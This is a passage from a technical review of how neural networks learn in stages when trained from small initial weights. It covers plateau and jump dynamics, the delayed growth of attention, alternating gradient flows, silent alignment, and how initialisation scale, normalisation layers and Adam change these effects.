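Modular addition, in which sums wrap around after 40, removes the first step of the staircase because every number occurs equally often with every label and so has the same label distribution. At first, all the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, and the network made no progress on the task. It succeeded only after they had formed a ring, which reflects the statistic with one context token.

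The order of learning is clearer in these experiments than in the theory. Yao and colleagues assume a polynomial activation with fixed coefficients, but most of their small feed-forward networks used the ReLU. The slope of a ReLU depends only on the sign of its input, so shrinking all the embeddings does not weaken the influence of context on the gradient. A polynomial can approximate a ReLU near zero only if its coefficients grow as the interval shrinks, and this growth cancels the additional small factors. The proof therefore applies to smooth activations and does not explain the staircase in the ReLU experiments.

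A test with the activation zᴷ fits the assumptions better. On modular addition with sequences of two, three or four numbers, the network learned the task only when K was at least the sequence length. This agrees with the theory, in which K limits the number of context tokens in the gradient. But a smaller K also limits which functions the network can represent, so the test does not isolate the effect of training dynamics.

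#### Attention and a language model

With attention, similar statistics appear in the gradients, weighted by how much attention each token receives. Yao and colleagues showed this with eight-token sequences in which one token determined the label and the other seven were noise. Attention to the noise tokens fell to nearly zero, after which their embeddings hardly changed.

Another experiment used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens of text. It compared the similarities between the embeddings of the 200 most frequent tokens with the similarities between the distributions of the tokens that follow them. The correlation between the two sets of similarities rose quickly from near zero to a peak, then declined to a stable level above zero. This fits the prediction that next-token statistics dominate early and other statistics contribute later.

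The evidence for the next step is less direct. A statistic with one context token is a table for each token. Yao and colleagues turned each table into a vector using weights fitted at each checkpoint. After the earliest part of training, these vectors predicted the similarities between held-out tokens with consistently low error. The fit shows that the tables contain enough information to reproduce much of the embedding structure, but not that this information caused it. The test also follows a single training run, so it does not establish that small initial weights produced the order.

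### The delayed growth of attention

In Im and colleagues' model, the attention weights can move away from zero as soon as the value matrices have changed. Standard transformers have separate query and key matrices, and the gradient of each contains the other as a factor, so both need time to grow from a small random start.

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyse this delay in a one-layer transformer with a tanh feed-forward layer. The inputs are fixed vectors, and the task is to classify sequences into two groups. While attention is nearly uniform, the output is approximately

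x̄·W_V·W₁·w₂,

where x̄ is the average input vector of the sequence, W_V is the value matrix, and W₁ and w₂ are the feed-forward weights. This product has three small factors and is of order δ³. The effect of attention scores also includes the query and key matrices, which makes it of order δ⁵. The gradients are therefore of order δ² for the value and feed-forward weights, but of order δ⁴ for the query and key matrices.

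The value and feed-forward weights take a time of order 1/δ to grow appreciably. In that time, a gradient of order δ⁴ changes the query and key matrices by about δ³, or a fraction δ² of their starting size. For δ = 0.01, that is one part in ten thousand.

Chen and Luo prove that the leading-order solution grows without limit from almost every random start, including those where the output is negatively correlated with the labels. They then show that the value matrix aligns with the average of yx̄, where y is the label, assuming a condition on the signs and relative directions of the weights that they do not derive from the initialisation. In a simulation, the share of weights that met this condition approached 100% within 200 steps.

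The second stage starts when the value and feed-forward weights have almost stopped changing. The query and key matrices then follow

dW_Q/dt = F·W_K,  dW_K/dt = Fᵀ·W_Q.

These are the equations of a two-layer linear network with F in place of the correlation matrix. F measures which matches between the last token and earlier tokens would reduce the remaining error. As in the linear network, both matrices approach rank one if F has a unique largest singular value. Chen and Luo assume the pause between the two stages and do not prove it.

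Both stages appeared in a one-layer model trained on synthetic data and in a two-layer model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The value and feed-forward weights aligned first, while the query and key weights hardly changed. During the plateau that followed, the query and key matrices became approximately low-rank.

#### Focus and dilution

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows the training of attention further in a simpler model, which has trainable embeddings, one attention head and an output matrix, but no value matrix or feed-forward layer. In its random training data, each new token either repeats the current one or is drawn according to fixed frequencies. Near zero, the output is a product of two small factors, so the initial plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/δ).

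During this wait, the embeddings align along a single line, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The model then approaches a saddle at which it predicts these frequencies whatever the current token is. Chen and colleagues prove that the saddle exists, but show only in simulations that training passes close to it. Near the saddle, the query and key weights grow exponentially, and the score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies. Every token therefore attends most to the most frequent one. In an experiment with token frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, attention from all positions to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550.

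This focus later weakens. As attention grows, it moves the frequent token's embedding in the opposite direction to those of the rare tokens. In the experiment, the rare tokens' embeddings shrank and their attention to the frequent token declined. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens then allow a new embedding direction to grow. The cycle of focus and dilution repeated for the second most frequent token.

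On WikiText, attention from the word "continue" changed in a similar way. It focused on whitespace, the dominant token, then spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. These experiments used the same one-layer model, so they test realistic text but not additional layers or heads.

### Architectures and assumptions compared

The models differ in which weights they train and in how many small factors separate input from output.

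| Analysis | Architecture | Main assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | Several attention layers, fixed token vectors, combined query–key matrix | Zero or extremely small start, very short time window | TinyStories, Pythia-1.4B |
| Yao and colleagues | Trainable embeddings with a feed-forward or attention layer | Polynomial activation and interchangeable positions in the feed-forward case | Arithmetic, 0.7-billion-parameter language model |
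| Chen and Luo | One attention and one feed-forward layer, fixed inputs | Two classes, alignment condition, pause before attention grows | Synthetic sequences, WikiText |
| Chen and colleagues | One attention layer with trainable embeddings | Random process with one frequent token, long sequences | Synthetic sequences, WikiText, TinyStories |

All three analyses that track the attention weights find that these weights grow late, because attention can only reweight information that other matrices pass on to the output. The initial wait differs because the shortest path to the output contains a different number of small matrices in each model. It contains one in Im and colleagues' model, which has no plateau; two in Chen and colleagues', which has a logarithmic wait; and three in Chen and Luo's, which has a wait of order 1/δ. How long attention stays inactive therefore depends on the residual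 connections and on which weights start small.

The Pythia and 0.7-billion-parameter models come closest to practical language models, but the comparisons with them are correlations between similarity patterns. The small models allow closer checks of individual stages but omit components such as layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. It is a separate question whether practical models start with small enough weights for any of these theories to apply.

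### Small initialisation, reasoning and memorisation

Chen and Luo cite experiments in which small initial weights helped transformers learn the reasoning aspects of their data instead of only memorising examples. One cited paper, *An analysis for reasoning bias of language models with small initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025), used a synthetic dataset with both reasoning and memorisation tasks.

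The staircase may explain why a network starts slowly when it has to memorise random labels. If each token appears in many examples, random labels give all tokens nearly the same label distribution, so the early gradients barely distinguish them. Many rules, such as ordinary addition, give each token a distinctive label distribution, so the token embeddings become useful early.

Some rules need only these single-token distributions. Yao and colleagues construct a task in which a first token, a or b, specifies whether to output the larger or the smaller of two numbers. Adding the label distributions of all three tokens and choosing the label with the highest total always gives the right answer. If the numbers are chosen from 1 to 10 and the task is to output the larger of 3 and 7, the totals are 0.65 for 3 and 0.73 for 7. The distributions of the two numbers make 3 and 7 the leading candidates,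 and the distribution of the first token gives a higher probability to 7.

Modular addition is slower to learn when every token has the same label distribution. Yao and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after division by M. When M was 4, 5, 10 or 20, the networks needed thousands of epochs to reach 95% accuracy on the training data. For the other values tested, they typically needed a few hundred. The slow values are those that divide 20, so every remainder occurs equally often among the numbers from 1 to 20 and the tokens' label distributions are identical. With M = 6, two remainders occur four times and the other four occur three times, which is enough to distinguish some tokens.

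Small initialisation favours tasks whose labels correlate with individual tokens. It does not speed up rule learning in general, since all of these tasks follow a rule. On modular addition, even models with embeddings fixed at random values initially learned faster than models with trainable ones, because random vectors already distinguish the numbers, while the early gradients push trainable embeddings together. Models with fixed embeddings built from the statistic with one context token also learned much faster than those with trainable embeddings.

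Well-organised embeddings are not enough either, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the information they contain. On modular addition, an attention-only model developed embeddings with a clear mathematical structure but still failed to learn the task, whereas the feed-forward network succeeded once its embeddings had formed a similar structure.

These arithmetic experiments measure how quickly a network fits its data, not whether it reasons. The training sets contained every possible pair of numbers, so a network could reach full accuracy either by learning the rule or by memorising the whole table. Telling these apart requires testing the network on combinations left out of training.

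## How the early phase ends and what follows it

The leading-order equation fails once the network's output is comparable in size to the target. A proof about the trained network has to carry the early-phase results past this point.

### From the first plateau to the next saddle

The simplest analysis splits training at the point where the weights reach a small size h that does not depend on δ. The leading-order equation describes the weights up to that point. Once they pass h, they are no longer tiny, so the loss falls within a time that does not depend on δ, and training arrives near a minimum or another saddle. At a saddle, the leading-order analysis can restart for the weights that are still small, with the residual replacing the target.

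This plan treats the drop as short compared with the wait, but that may be true only when δ is very small. In the network abx with s = 1 and equal weights, the output takes 2.2 units of time to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its final value. With δ = 0.01, this climb takes up 39% of the training time needed to reach nine tenths. The share falls to 11% at δ = 10⁻⁸ and reaches 1% only at about δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With three small weights, as in abcx, the share is already 2% at δ = 0.01, because the wait grows like 1/δ.

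Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, make the first handover rigorous. Suppose the leading-order equation turns the weights towards a direction w* where the correlation function N has a positive, strict local maximum on the sphere. Now start training exactly along w*, set the clock to zero when the weights leave the origin, and let δ shrink. The training paths converge to a single limiting path. For a network of degree 2, training from any start that aligns with w* follows this path with an error of at most order

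δ^(Δ/(Δ + 8N(w*))),

over any fixed stretch of time after the escape. Here Δ is the gap between the growth rate along w* and the fastest growth rate of a deviation from it. A similar bound holds for higher degrees, after a longer wait. Instead of a fixed h, the proof hands over at a size that shrinks slowly with δ, so the misalignment left at that moment also vanishes in the limit.

One example is the network w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ with loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)². Near zero, w₁ grows like e¹⁶ᵗ and w₂ like e⁴ᵗ. If both start at δ/√2, then w₂ is only of order δ^(3/4) when w₁ reaches order one. In the limit δ → 0, the path ends at the saddle (2, 0), but training from a small nonzero δ passes near the saddle and continues to the minimum at (2, 1).

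| δ | w₁ at half its final value | w₂ at half its final value | Closest distance to the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | t = 0.17 | t = 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | t = 0.46 | t = 1.68 | 0.011 |

The theorem's exponent is 12/76 ≈ 0.16 in this case, so the guarantee is much weaker than the actual δ^(3/4). The guarantee also ends near the first saddle, because the theorem covers only a fixed stretch of time and leaving that saddle takes another period of order log(1/δ). Like the earlier theorems, this one excludes ReLU networks.

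### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin and colleagues model the cycle of plateaus and drops in a two-layer network's loss with an algorithm called alternating gradient flows. It divides neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones.

1. At the start, all neurons are dormant and the residual equals the target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, its correlation with the current residual, while the algorithm keeps a running total of that utility.
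3. The neuron whose total first reaches its threshold becomes active.
4. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss until they converge. This gives a new residual, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The algorithm stops when no dormant neuron is left or the network has reached a local minimum. The jump times follow from the growth law derived earlier. At degree 2, a neuron activates when the time integral of 2U(ŵ) reaches log(1/‖w(0)‖), and at higher degrees the threshold is of order 1/‖w(0)‖ᴸ⁻². Neurons that do not activate in one round keep the norm and direction they have reached, which gives them an advantage in the next round over starting afresh.

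#### A feature that training later discards

The algorithm is simplest in diagonal linear networks. They multiply each input xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, so every input has its own copy of the two-weight network. If time is measured in units of log(1/δ), the total for an input changes at a rate equal to that input's correlation with the residual. The coefficient leaves zero when the total reaches 1 or −1.

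Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance one, and x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus noise that brings its variance to one. The target is y = x₁ + 0.8x₂. The correlations of x₁, x₂ and x₃ with the target are 1, 0.8 and 1.08, so training goes through the following stages.

| Time | Input that activates | Coefficients after the drop | Loss after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | (0, 0, 0) | 0.82 |
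| 0.93 | x₃ | (0, 0, 1.08) | 0.24 |
| 1.14 | x₁ | (0.55, 0, 0.75) | 0.14 |
| 1.79 | x₂ | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0 |

The network first learns to use x₃, which correlates best with the target, and drops it once x₁ and x₂ explain the target without it. So a feature learned early need not last to the end of training, and the number of active features need not rise at every step.

#### Fourier features in modular addition

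The main new application is addition modulo p. Kunin and colleagues represent each number a by shifting a fixed list of p values, the template, by a places. A network with squared activations receives the shifted templates for a and b and must output the one for a + b.

A template is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficients measure how strongly each frequency contributes. Kunin and colleagues prove that a neuron's utility is largest when its three weight vectors are all cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency, with matching phases. This maximum is proportional to the cube of the size of that frequency's coefficient. Six or more such neurons can together fit the frequency completely. It then no longer contributes to the utility of the dormant neurons, which turn towards the next strongest frequency. The network therefore learns the frequencies in order of coefficient size, starting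 with the largest.

In the simulation, p was 20 and the template had coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the formula, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Halving a coefficient makes the predicted wait eight times longer, ignoring any growth of the dormant neurons during earlier stages. Gradient descent with 18 neurons closely followed the algorithm's predictions.

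The analysis simplifies the algorithm by letting all neurons of one frequency activate together. In this task, only simulations support the link between the algorithm and gradient flow. The order of the frequencies also depends on the template. The common encoding that marks each number with a single 1 among zeros gives all frequencies coefficients of the same size, so the data do not determine which comes first.

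*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to longer sequences and to operations whose order matters, such as rotating and reflecting a triangle. These operations form a group, and its irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks into which the group's action can be split, take the place of frequencies. A two-layer network that starts near zero learns them one at a time, in an order set by how strongly each contributes to the encoding. The number of neurons it needs to solve the task grows exponentially with sequence length.

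### Where the sequence of jumps is proved

When time is measured in units of the waiting time, plateaus keep a fixed length as δ shrinks, while the drops between them become instantaneous. The expected limit is a jump process, in which the weights stay at one saddle and then move instantly to the next. In support of this, Kunin and colleagues cite a 2011 theorem by Bakhtin, which shows that smooth systems have such a limit when they start at a critical point and are disturbed by vanishing noise. For neural networks, proofs exist only for particular models.

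| Model | What is proved | Assumed or still open |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear, two layers (Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*) | The full jump process | Inputs without special linear dependencies |
| Diagonal linear, deeper (Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*) | Training passes close to every predicted saddle and ends at the predicted solution | For each input, one starting weight is smallest in size |
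| ReLU, two layers (Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*) | The full jump process | Perpendicular inputs, both layers start at matching sizes |
| Linear, two layers (Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*) | Singular values emerge from the largest down | Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, structured random start |
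| Linear, deeper (Jacot and colleagues) | The path from the origin to a rank-one saddle | Later saddles are a conjecture |
| General two-layer networks (Kunin and colleagues) | No general proof | The match between the algorithm and gradient flow |

#### Diagonal linear networks

For two layers, the limit that Pesme and Flammarion found resembles LARS, a classical procedure that adds variables to a linear regression one at a time. Kunin and colleagues prove that alternating gradient flows produce the same saddles and jump times as δ goes to zero. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) adapts the proof to networks that start from pretrained coefficients, which give the running totals a head start.

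In deeper networks, the starting weights affect the outcome even in the limit of small initialisation. Zhao and colleagues describe the wait for each input as a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the input's correlation with the residual, and the distance depends on the relative sizes and signs of its starting weights. For example, if an input's weights in a three-layer network start in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.5, the distance is 1.21 if the coefficient becomes positive and 2.42 if it becomes negative.

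These distances also determine which solution the network reaches when many fit the data. In the small-initialisation limit, it reaches the one that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, each multiplied by its distance, so a negative coefficient for this input adds twice as much to the sum as a positive one of the same size. In a standard two-layer network, all the distances are equal in the limit, because the factor log(1/δ) outweighs differences between starting weights.

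#### ReLU networks on perpendicular inputs

With perpendicular inputs, fitting one example has no direct effect on a neuron's response to another. Each neuron starts active on about half the examples. During alignment, it switches off on those whose label has the opposite sign to its output weight, and it never becomes active on them again. In units of log(1/δ), its norm exponent then rises from −1 towards 0 at the rate

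√(sum of squared labels of its unfitted examples)/n.

The first neuron to reach 0 jumps to its final size and fits all its examples.

For instance, with 100 examples of label 1, a neuron that covers 64 of them grows at rate 0.08 and jumps at time 12.5. By then, another neuron that covers 49 has reached an exponent of −0.125. If 33 of its examples are now fitted, its rate falls from 0.07 to 0.04, and it jumps after a further 3.1 units of time, rather than the 25 it would have needed without its earlier growth.

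Town and colleagues prove that training converges to this process by following each jump through several phases. The neuron grows slowly until its norm is a small power of δ, then quickly fits its examples. The remaining small neurons then turn to match the new residual. The researchers must track the growth that losing neurons carry from one saddle to the next. They must also show that when a new neuron responds to examples that earlier neurons have fitted, it does not spoil the fit on those examples.

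For the network to fit all the training examples, each example needs a neuron that is active on it and has the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼. With 1,000 examples and 40 neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most about 1%. The required width therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples whose labels share its sign, so about log n jumps are enough to fit nearly all of them. When all labels are 1 or −1 and n is large, the sum of squared weights at the end is, with high probability, at most five times the smallest possible for a perfect fit. Reaching the smallest value would require one neuron that is active on all positive examples and another that is active on all negative ones. A random initialisation provides such neurons only if the width is exponential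 in n.

#### Linear networks

In a two-layer linear network with several outputs, the features are directions shared by all neurons, so Kunin and colleagues apply their algorithm to pairs of input and output directions instead of single neurons. The rank of the network's map rises by one at each jump. They conjecture formulas for the maps, loss levels and jump times. These formulas agree well with simulations on Gaussian inputs.

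Martin and colleagues prove the ordering from a random start for the special case in the table. The output layer starts at zero, and the first layer starts as a small multiple of a random matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. By time t, the network has learned the singular values above about log(1/δ)/t, up to the number its width allows. With finitely many singular values, the loss falls in separate jumps. When the numbers of inputs, outputs and neurons all grow in proportion, the singular values can fill a continuous range, and the jumps merge into a smooth decline. The network still learns strong directions before weak ones, but the loss curve has no steps after the first plateau.

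### Why a large network can follow a small one's path

During a plateau, a network with hundreds of neurons may compute a function that a single neuron could compute. Zhang and colleagues explain this with two facts about gradient flow that hold for any training data and for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers.

The first concerns fixed points, where the gradient is zero. Any fixed point of a narrow network corresponds to a fixed point of every wider network with the same architecture. One way to construct it is to duplicate a neuron and divide its output weight between the copies. Another is to add a neuron with all its weights at zero, provided that such a neuron outputs zero for every input. In ReLU networks, the copies can also be rescaled, and in linear networks, the new neuron's weights can be combinations of the other neurons' weights. So the best possible one-neuron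 network becomes a fixed point of the large network. It is usually a saddle, because the extra neurons could still lower the loss.

The same constructions give invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves if it starts on them. Suppose two ReLU neurons have input and output weights satisfying w₂ = γw₁ and a₂ = γa₁, with γ positive. They are active on the same inputs, so every gradient component of the second neuron is γ times that of the first. The ratio therefore stays fixed, and together the neurons compute (1 + γ²)a₁σ(w₁·x), which a single neuron could compute. Each such relationship reduces the effective number of neurons by one.

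Early alignment makes the weights low-rank in linear networks and sparse in quadratic ones, which brings them close to one of these manifolds. The weights then stay close to the manifold until they near a fixed point on it, where the next direction or neuron begins to grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that the fixed points and manifolds exist, but their argument that training stays close to the manifolds is heuristic.

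Kumar and Haupt prove that, under certain conditions, if the direction w* has zeros in the right pattern, the corresponding weights stay near zero through the first drop in the loss, until training reaches the next saddle. In their experiment, they trained a network of 50 neurons with squared activations to match a network with two. Few weights were large just before training escaped the first saddle, and the same pattern remained 5,000 steps later, at the next plateau.

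Training can proceed in stages even without a small initialisation. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. These weights lie near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell immediately, and plateaus and further drops appeared only later.

#### The tanh counterexample

A network whose weights align early may not go on to learn in stages. A two-layer tanh network behaves almost like a linear one while its weights are small, so they first approach rank one. But tanh is not homogeneous, so neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional as the weights grow. When z = 0.01, tanh(2z) and 2·tanh(z) differ by about one part in 10,000, but when z = 1 they are 0.96 and 1.52.

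Two tanh neurons on the same line therefore have different outputs and gradients once their weights are large. Rank-one weights no longer confine training to functions that one neuron could compute, so nothing guides it to the one-neuron saddle. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the weights aligned early, but later training did not follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern. By contrast, a network with the activation z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, did learn in stages. The escape law for deep tanh networks still holds because it describes only the first departure from zero.

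### Two ReLU neurons that meet and then separate

A plateau can also end without a dormant neuron becoming active. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues analyse a two-neuron ReLU network that learns from another of the same form. All output weights are fixed at one, and the inputs are standard normal. The target neurons have unit weight vectors v₁ and v₂ at an angle of at most 90 degrees.

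Since only the input weights are trained, the network has degree 1. Its gradient does not vanish near zero, so training leaves the origin without a long delay. Small weights turn quickly, at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖. Both neurons soon point close to the bisector of v₁ and v₂ and then grow together. For typical initialisations, they reach a neighbourhood of a saddle in a time independent of δ. At this saddle the two neurons are identical, so the network is equivalent to a single neuron along the bisector.

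The leading-order equation explains why the two neurons meet but not why they separate. Li and colleagues prove that, for weights of fixed length, the correlation with the target is largest when both neurons lie exactly on the bisector. They separate only because of the term for the network's output, which penalises overlap between their outputs. Alternating gradient flows do not cover this plateau either, because they assume that the active neurons have reached a local minimum of their own loss.

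Near the saddle, the difference between the neurons along v₁ − v₂ grows like exp(μt), where μ depends on the angle. Let r be the average starting norm and a the initial difference along this direction. Up to a bounded error, the time until the neurons visibly leave the bisector is

(1/μ)·log(r^μ/a).

For random weights in d dimensions, a is typically about r/√d. At 90 degrees, μ is about 0.60, and the time is roughly 0.68·log(1/r) + 0.84·log d. Reducing r tenfold then adds 1.6 units of time. At 30 degrees, μ is 0.17, and the same reduction adds 11 units.

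The formula applies only when the neurons start on opposite sides of the bisector and both have positive components along it, which happens with constant probability under random initialisation. A separate theorem shows that the network eventually recovers both target neurons from almost every initialisation, at any scale, but it does not bound how long this takes.

### Silent alignment

Alignment also changes the tangent kernel, which determines how training on one example changes the network's predictions on others. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found that this kernel can take its final shape before the loss has noticeably changed, an effect they called silent alignment.

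Take a two-layer linear network with one output, first-layer matrix W and output weights a, and whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let β be the unit vector along the target's weights and s their length. Within a time of order 1/s, W approaches aβᵀ. The kernel is then approximately

‖a‖²·(x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)),

so similarity along β counts twice as much as similarity in any other direction. The loss starts to fall only after a time of order log(1/δ)/s. From then on ‖a‖² grows, but the expression in brackets hardly changes.

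When a kernel changes only in scale, the network's predictions follow the same path as under a fixed kernel, but at a different speed. The trained network therefore computes almost the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, with a difference of order δᴸ for a network of degree L. Kernel regression uses fixed features, but here, unlike in the lazy regime, those features come from the data.

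Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at about time 50, while the kernel's size and the loss began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on new images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. In deep linear networks, the alignment time and the waiting time depend on δ in the same way, so the gap between them is less clear in theory, but experiments still showed a gap.

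When a network has several outputs, the directions can align long before the network learns them all. In the setting of Martin and colleagues, the singular directions of the network's map align within a time that does not depend on δ, and the singular values emerge later, one after another.

Silent alignment weakens when the inputs are not whitened. The early gradient then points along the correlation between inputs and targets, which generally differs from the direction of the best fit. The kernel therefore has to keep changing direction while the loss falls, and the trained network's predictions deviate from those of regression with its final kernel.

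## Ordinary initialisation scales, gradient noise and other optimisers

Most of the results so far assume very small starting weights, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Practical training usually starts from larger weights, estimates each gradient from a few examples, and often uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient before every step.

### Initialisation scales of language models

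Language models often start from weights with a fixed standard deviation, such as 0.02, whatever the model's width. For a layer with d inputs, a standard deviation of 0.02 corresponds to the exponent γ = log(1/0.02)/log(d), and the initialisation counts as small when γ is above ½.

| Inputs to the layer | γ | Width-corrected factor, 0.02·√d |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
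| 4,096 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| 12,288 | 0.42 | 2.2 |

The same value is just inside the small range at width 768 but outside it above width 2,500. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* therefore recommends holding γ fixed, rather than the standard deviation, as a network gets wider.

Layers within one model can also fall on different sides of the boundary. The last matrix of a feed-forward layer often has four times as many inputs as the model's width, which at width 768 gives 3,072 inputs and γ = 0.49. But designers usually multiply this matrix's starting weights by a further √(1/(2L)), where L is the number of layers, so that the output does not grow with depth, as *UltraMemV2* (2025) explains. With 12 layers, this raises γ to 0.69.

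Even γ = 0.59 leaves little time for alignment. Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study wide two-layer networks with tanh-like activations, scaled so that the correlation between inputs and target has length one. The first drop in the loss ends at a time of about (γ − ½)·log m, where m is the width. For m = 768, this is 3.3 at γ = 1 but only 0.6 at γ = 0.59, which is long enough for small weights to grow by a factor of about 1.8. In the two-weight network abx, that much growth reduces a small misalignment only about threefold. This time shrinks smoothly as γ approaches ½, so a network just inside the small range behaves much like one just outside it.

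### Plateaus and learning order at larger scales

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the scale of the random initialisation gradually shortened the plateaus, and training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

Two independent copies of abx, with singular values 2 and 1, show how the order of learning can persist when the plateaus disappear. If all weights start at 0.01, the two outputs reach half their final values at times 2.5 and 4.6. If the weights start at 0.5, the times are 0.49 and 0.55. The stronger direction is still learned first, but the gap between the two times is much shorter than the time either output takes to rise, so the loss falls in one smooth drop.

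Large, low-rank initial weights can produce plateaus later in training. If they already have the rank that the target requires, the loss falls quickly without a plateau, but the network still learns low-rank features. A smooth exponential loss curve is therefore not enough to identify lazy training. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that feature learning is stronger the closer the initial weights are to those of an effectively narrow network. Small weights and large low-rank weights are close in this sense, but large random weights almost never are.

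### Normalisation layers

Counting powers of δ assumes that smaller weights produce a smaller output. This assumption fails with normalisation layers. RMSNorm, which many language models use, divides a vector h by √(mean of h² + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose h affects the output only through the RMSNorm layer. If the mean of h² is far above ε, multiplying h by a constant does not change the output, so the network is homogeneous of degree 0 in the last weights that produce h. The gradient of these weights grows like 1/δ as δ shrinks, and gradient flow changes their direction but not their norm. They have no saddle at zero to escape. If the mean of h² is far below ε, RMSNorm multiplies h by 1/√ε, and the usual power counting applies.

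Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* that both cases occur at realistic settings. At width 2,048, the mean square starts near 5 × 10⁻⁴ for γ = ½ and near 2 × 10⁻⁷ for γ = 1, and a common value of ε is 10⁻⁵.

They trained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. Raising γ from ½ to 1 lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in the smallest model but by only 0.003 in the largest. They blame the value of ε and the attention sink, a tendency to attend to the first token whatever it is, which was stronger after a small start. Two changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model supported this:

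| Change | Fall in loss at γ = ½ | Fall in loss at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Then adding a gate to each attention head | 0.004 | 0.047 |

With both changes, the model with γ = 1 scored 25.0% on average over eight benchmarks, compared with 22.5% at γ = ½.

At γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices gathered around a few directions early in training and spread out later, but no such phase appeared at γ = ½. A model of width 2,048 initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02 has γ = 0.51, so it is much closer to the run without early alignment.

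These experiments show that a smaller initialisation can help a language model, but they do not confirm that the leading-order theory explains why. Lowering ε makes RMSNorm insensitive to the scale of its input, which makes the model less like the homogeneous networks in the proofs.

Nor was the smallest start the best, since the loss rose again when γ exceeded 1. Hang and colleagues explain this by comparing two signals at the start of training: the token embedding, which the residual connections carry forward, and the contributions that the layers add to it. The embedding has a norm of about d^(½−γ). RMSNorm rescales it to √d, and two weight matrices then each multiply it by about d^(½−γ). The result has norm d^(3/2−2γ), so the ratio of the layers' contribution to the embedding is

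d^(1−γ).

For d = 2,048, the ratio is 45 at γ = ½, 1 at γ = 1 and 0.15 at γ = 1.25. Above γ = 1, the untrained network does little more than copy its input. The best scale in these models therefore balances two signals, whereas the theory takes δ to zero.

### Adam and sign descent

Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running average of that component's recent size. If the gradient changes slowly, every weight then moves at about the same speed, set by the learning rate. The idealised version, sign descent, uses only the sign of each component, so a gradient of order δᴸ⁻¹ produces the same step as one of order one. Powers of δ therefore no longer determine the waiting time.

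The table shows how large the effect is for the network abcx with target y = x and equal weights. It gives the approximate number of steps the weights take to grow from δ to 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.001.

| δ | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 990,000 | 99 |

Sign descent can also change which direction the network learns first. For example, a diagonal linear network might have two uncorrelated inputs of variance one, whose correlations with the target are 2 and 1. Under gradient descent, the first input's pair of weights grows at twice the rate of the second's. Under sign descent, all four weights grow at the same rate if they start equal and positive. Each weight in the first pair has to reach √2, while those in the second only have to reach 1, so the network finishes learning the more weakly correlated input first.

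Adam adds its own small constant ε to the denominator, and this restores the old behaviour for extremely small gradients. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) analyses a version without running averages, in which a weight with gradient g moves at speed |g|/(|g| + ε). The time this version takes to approach its target is exactly the time for sign descent plus ε times the time for gradient flow. Applied to the growth of abcx from δ to 0.1, the same calculation gives

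(0.1 − δ) + ε·(1/δ − 10).

With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, the second term becomes as large as the first only when δ is near 10⁻⁷. Gradient flow's power laws apply again below that scale, but the starting weights used in practice are far larger.

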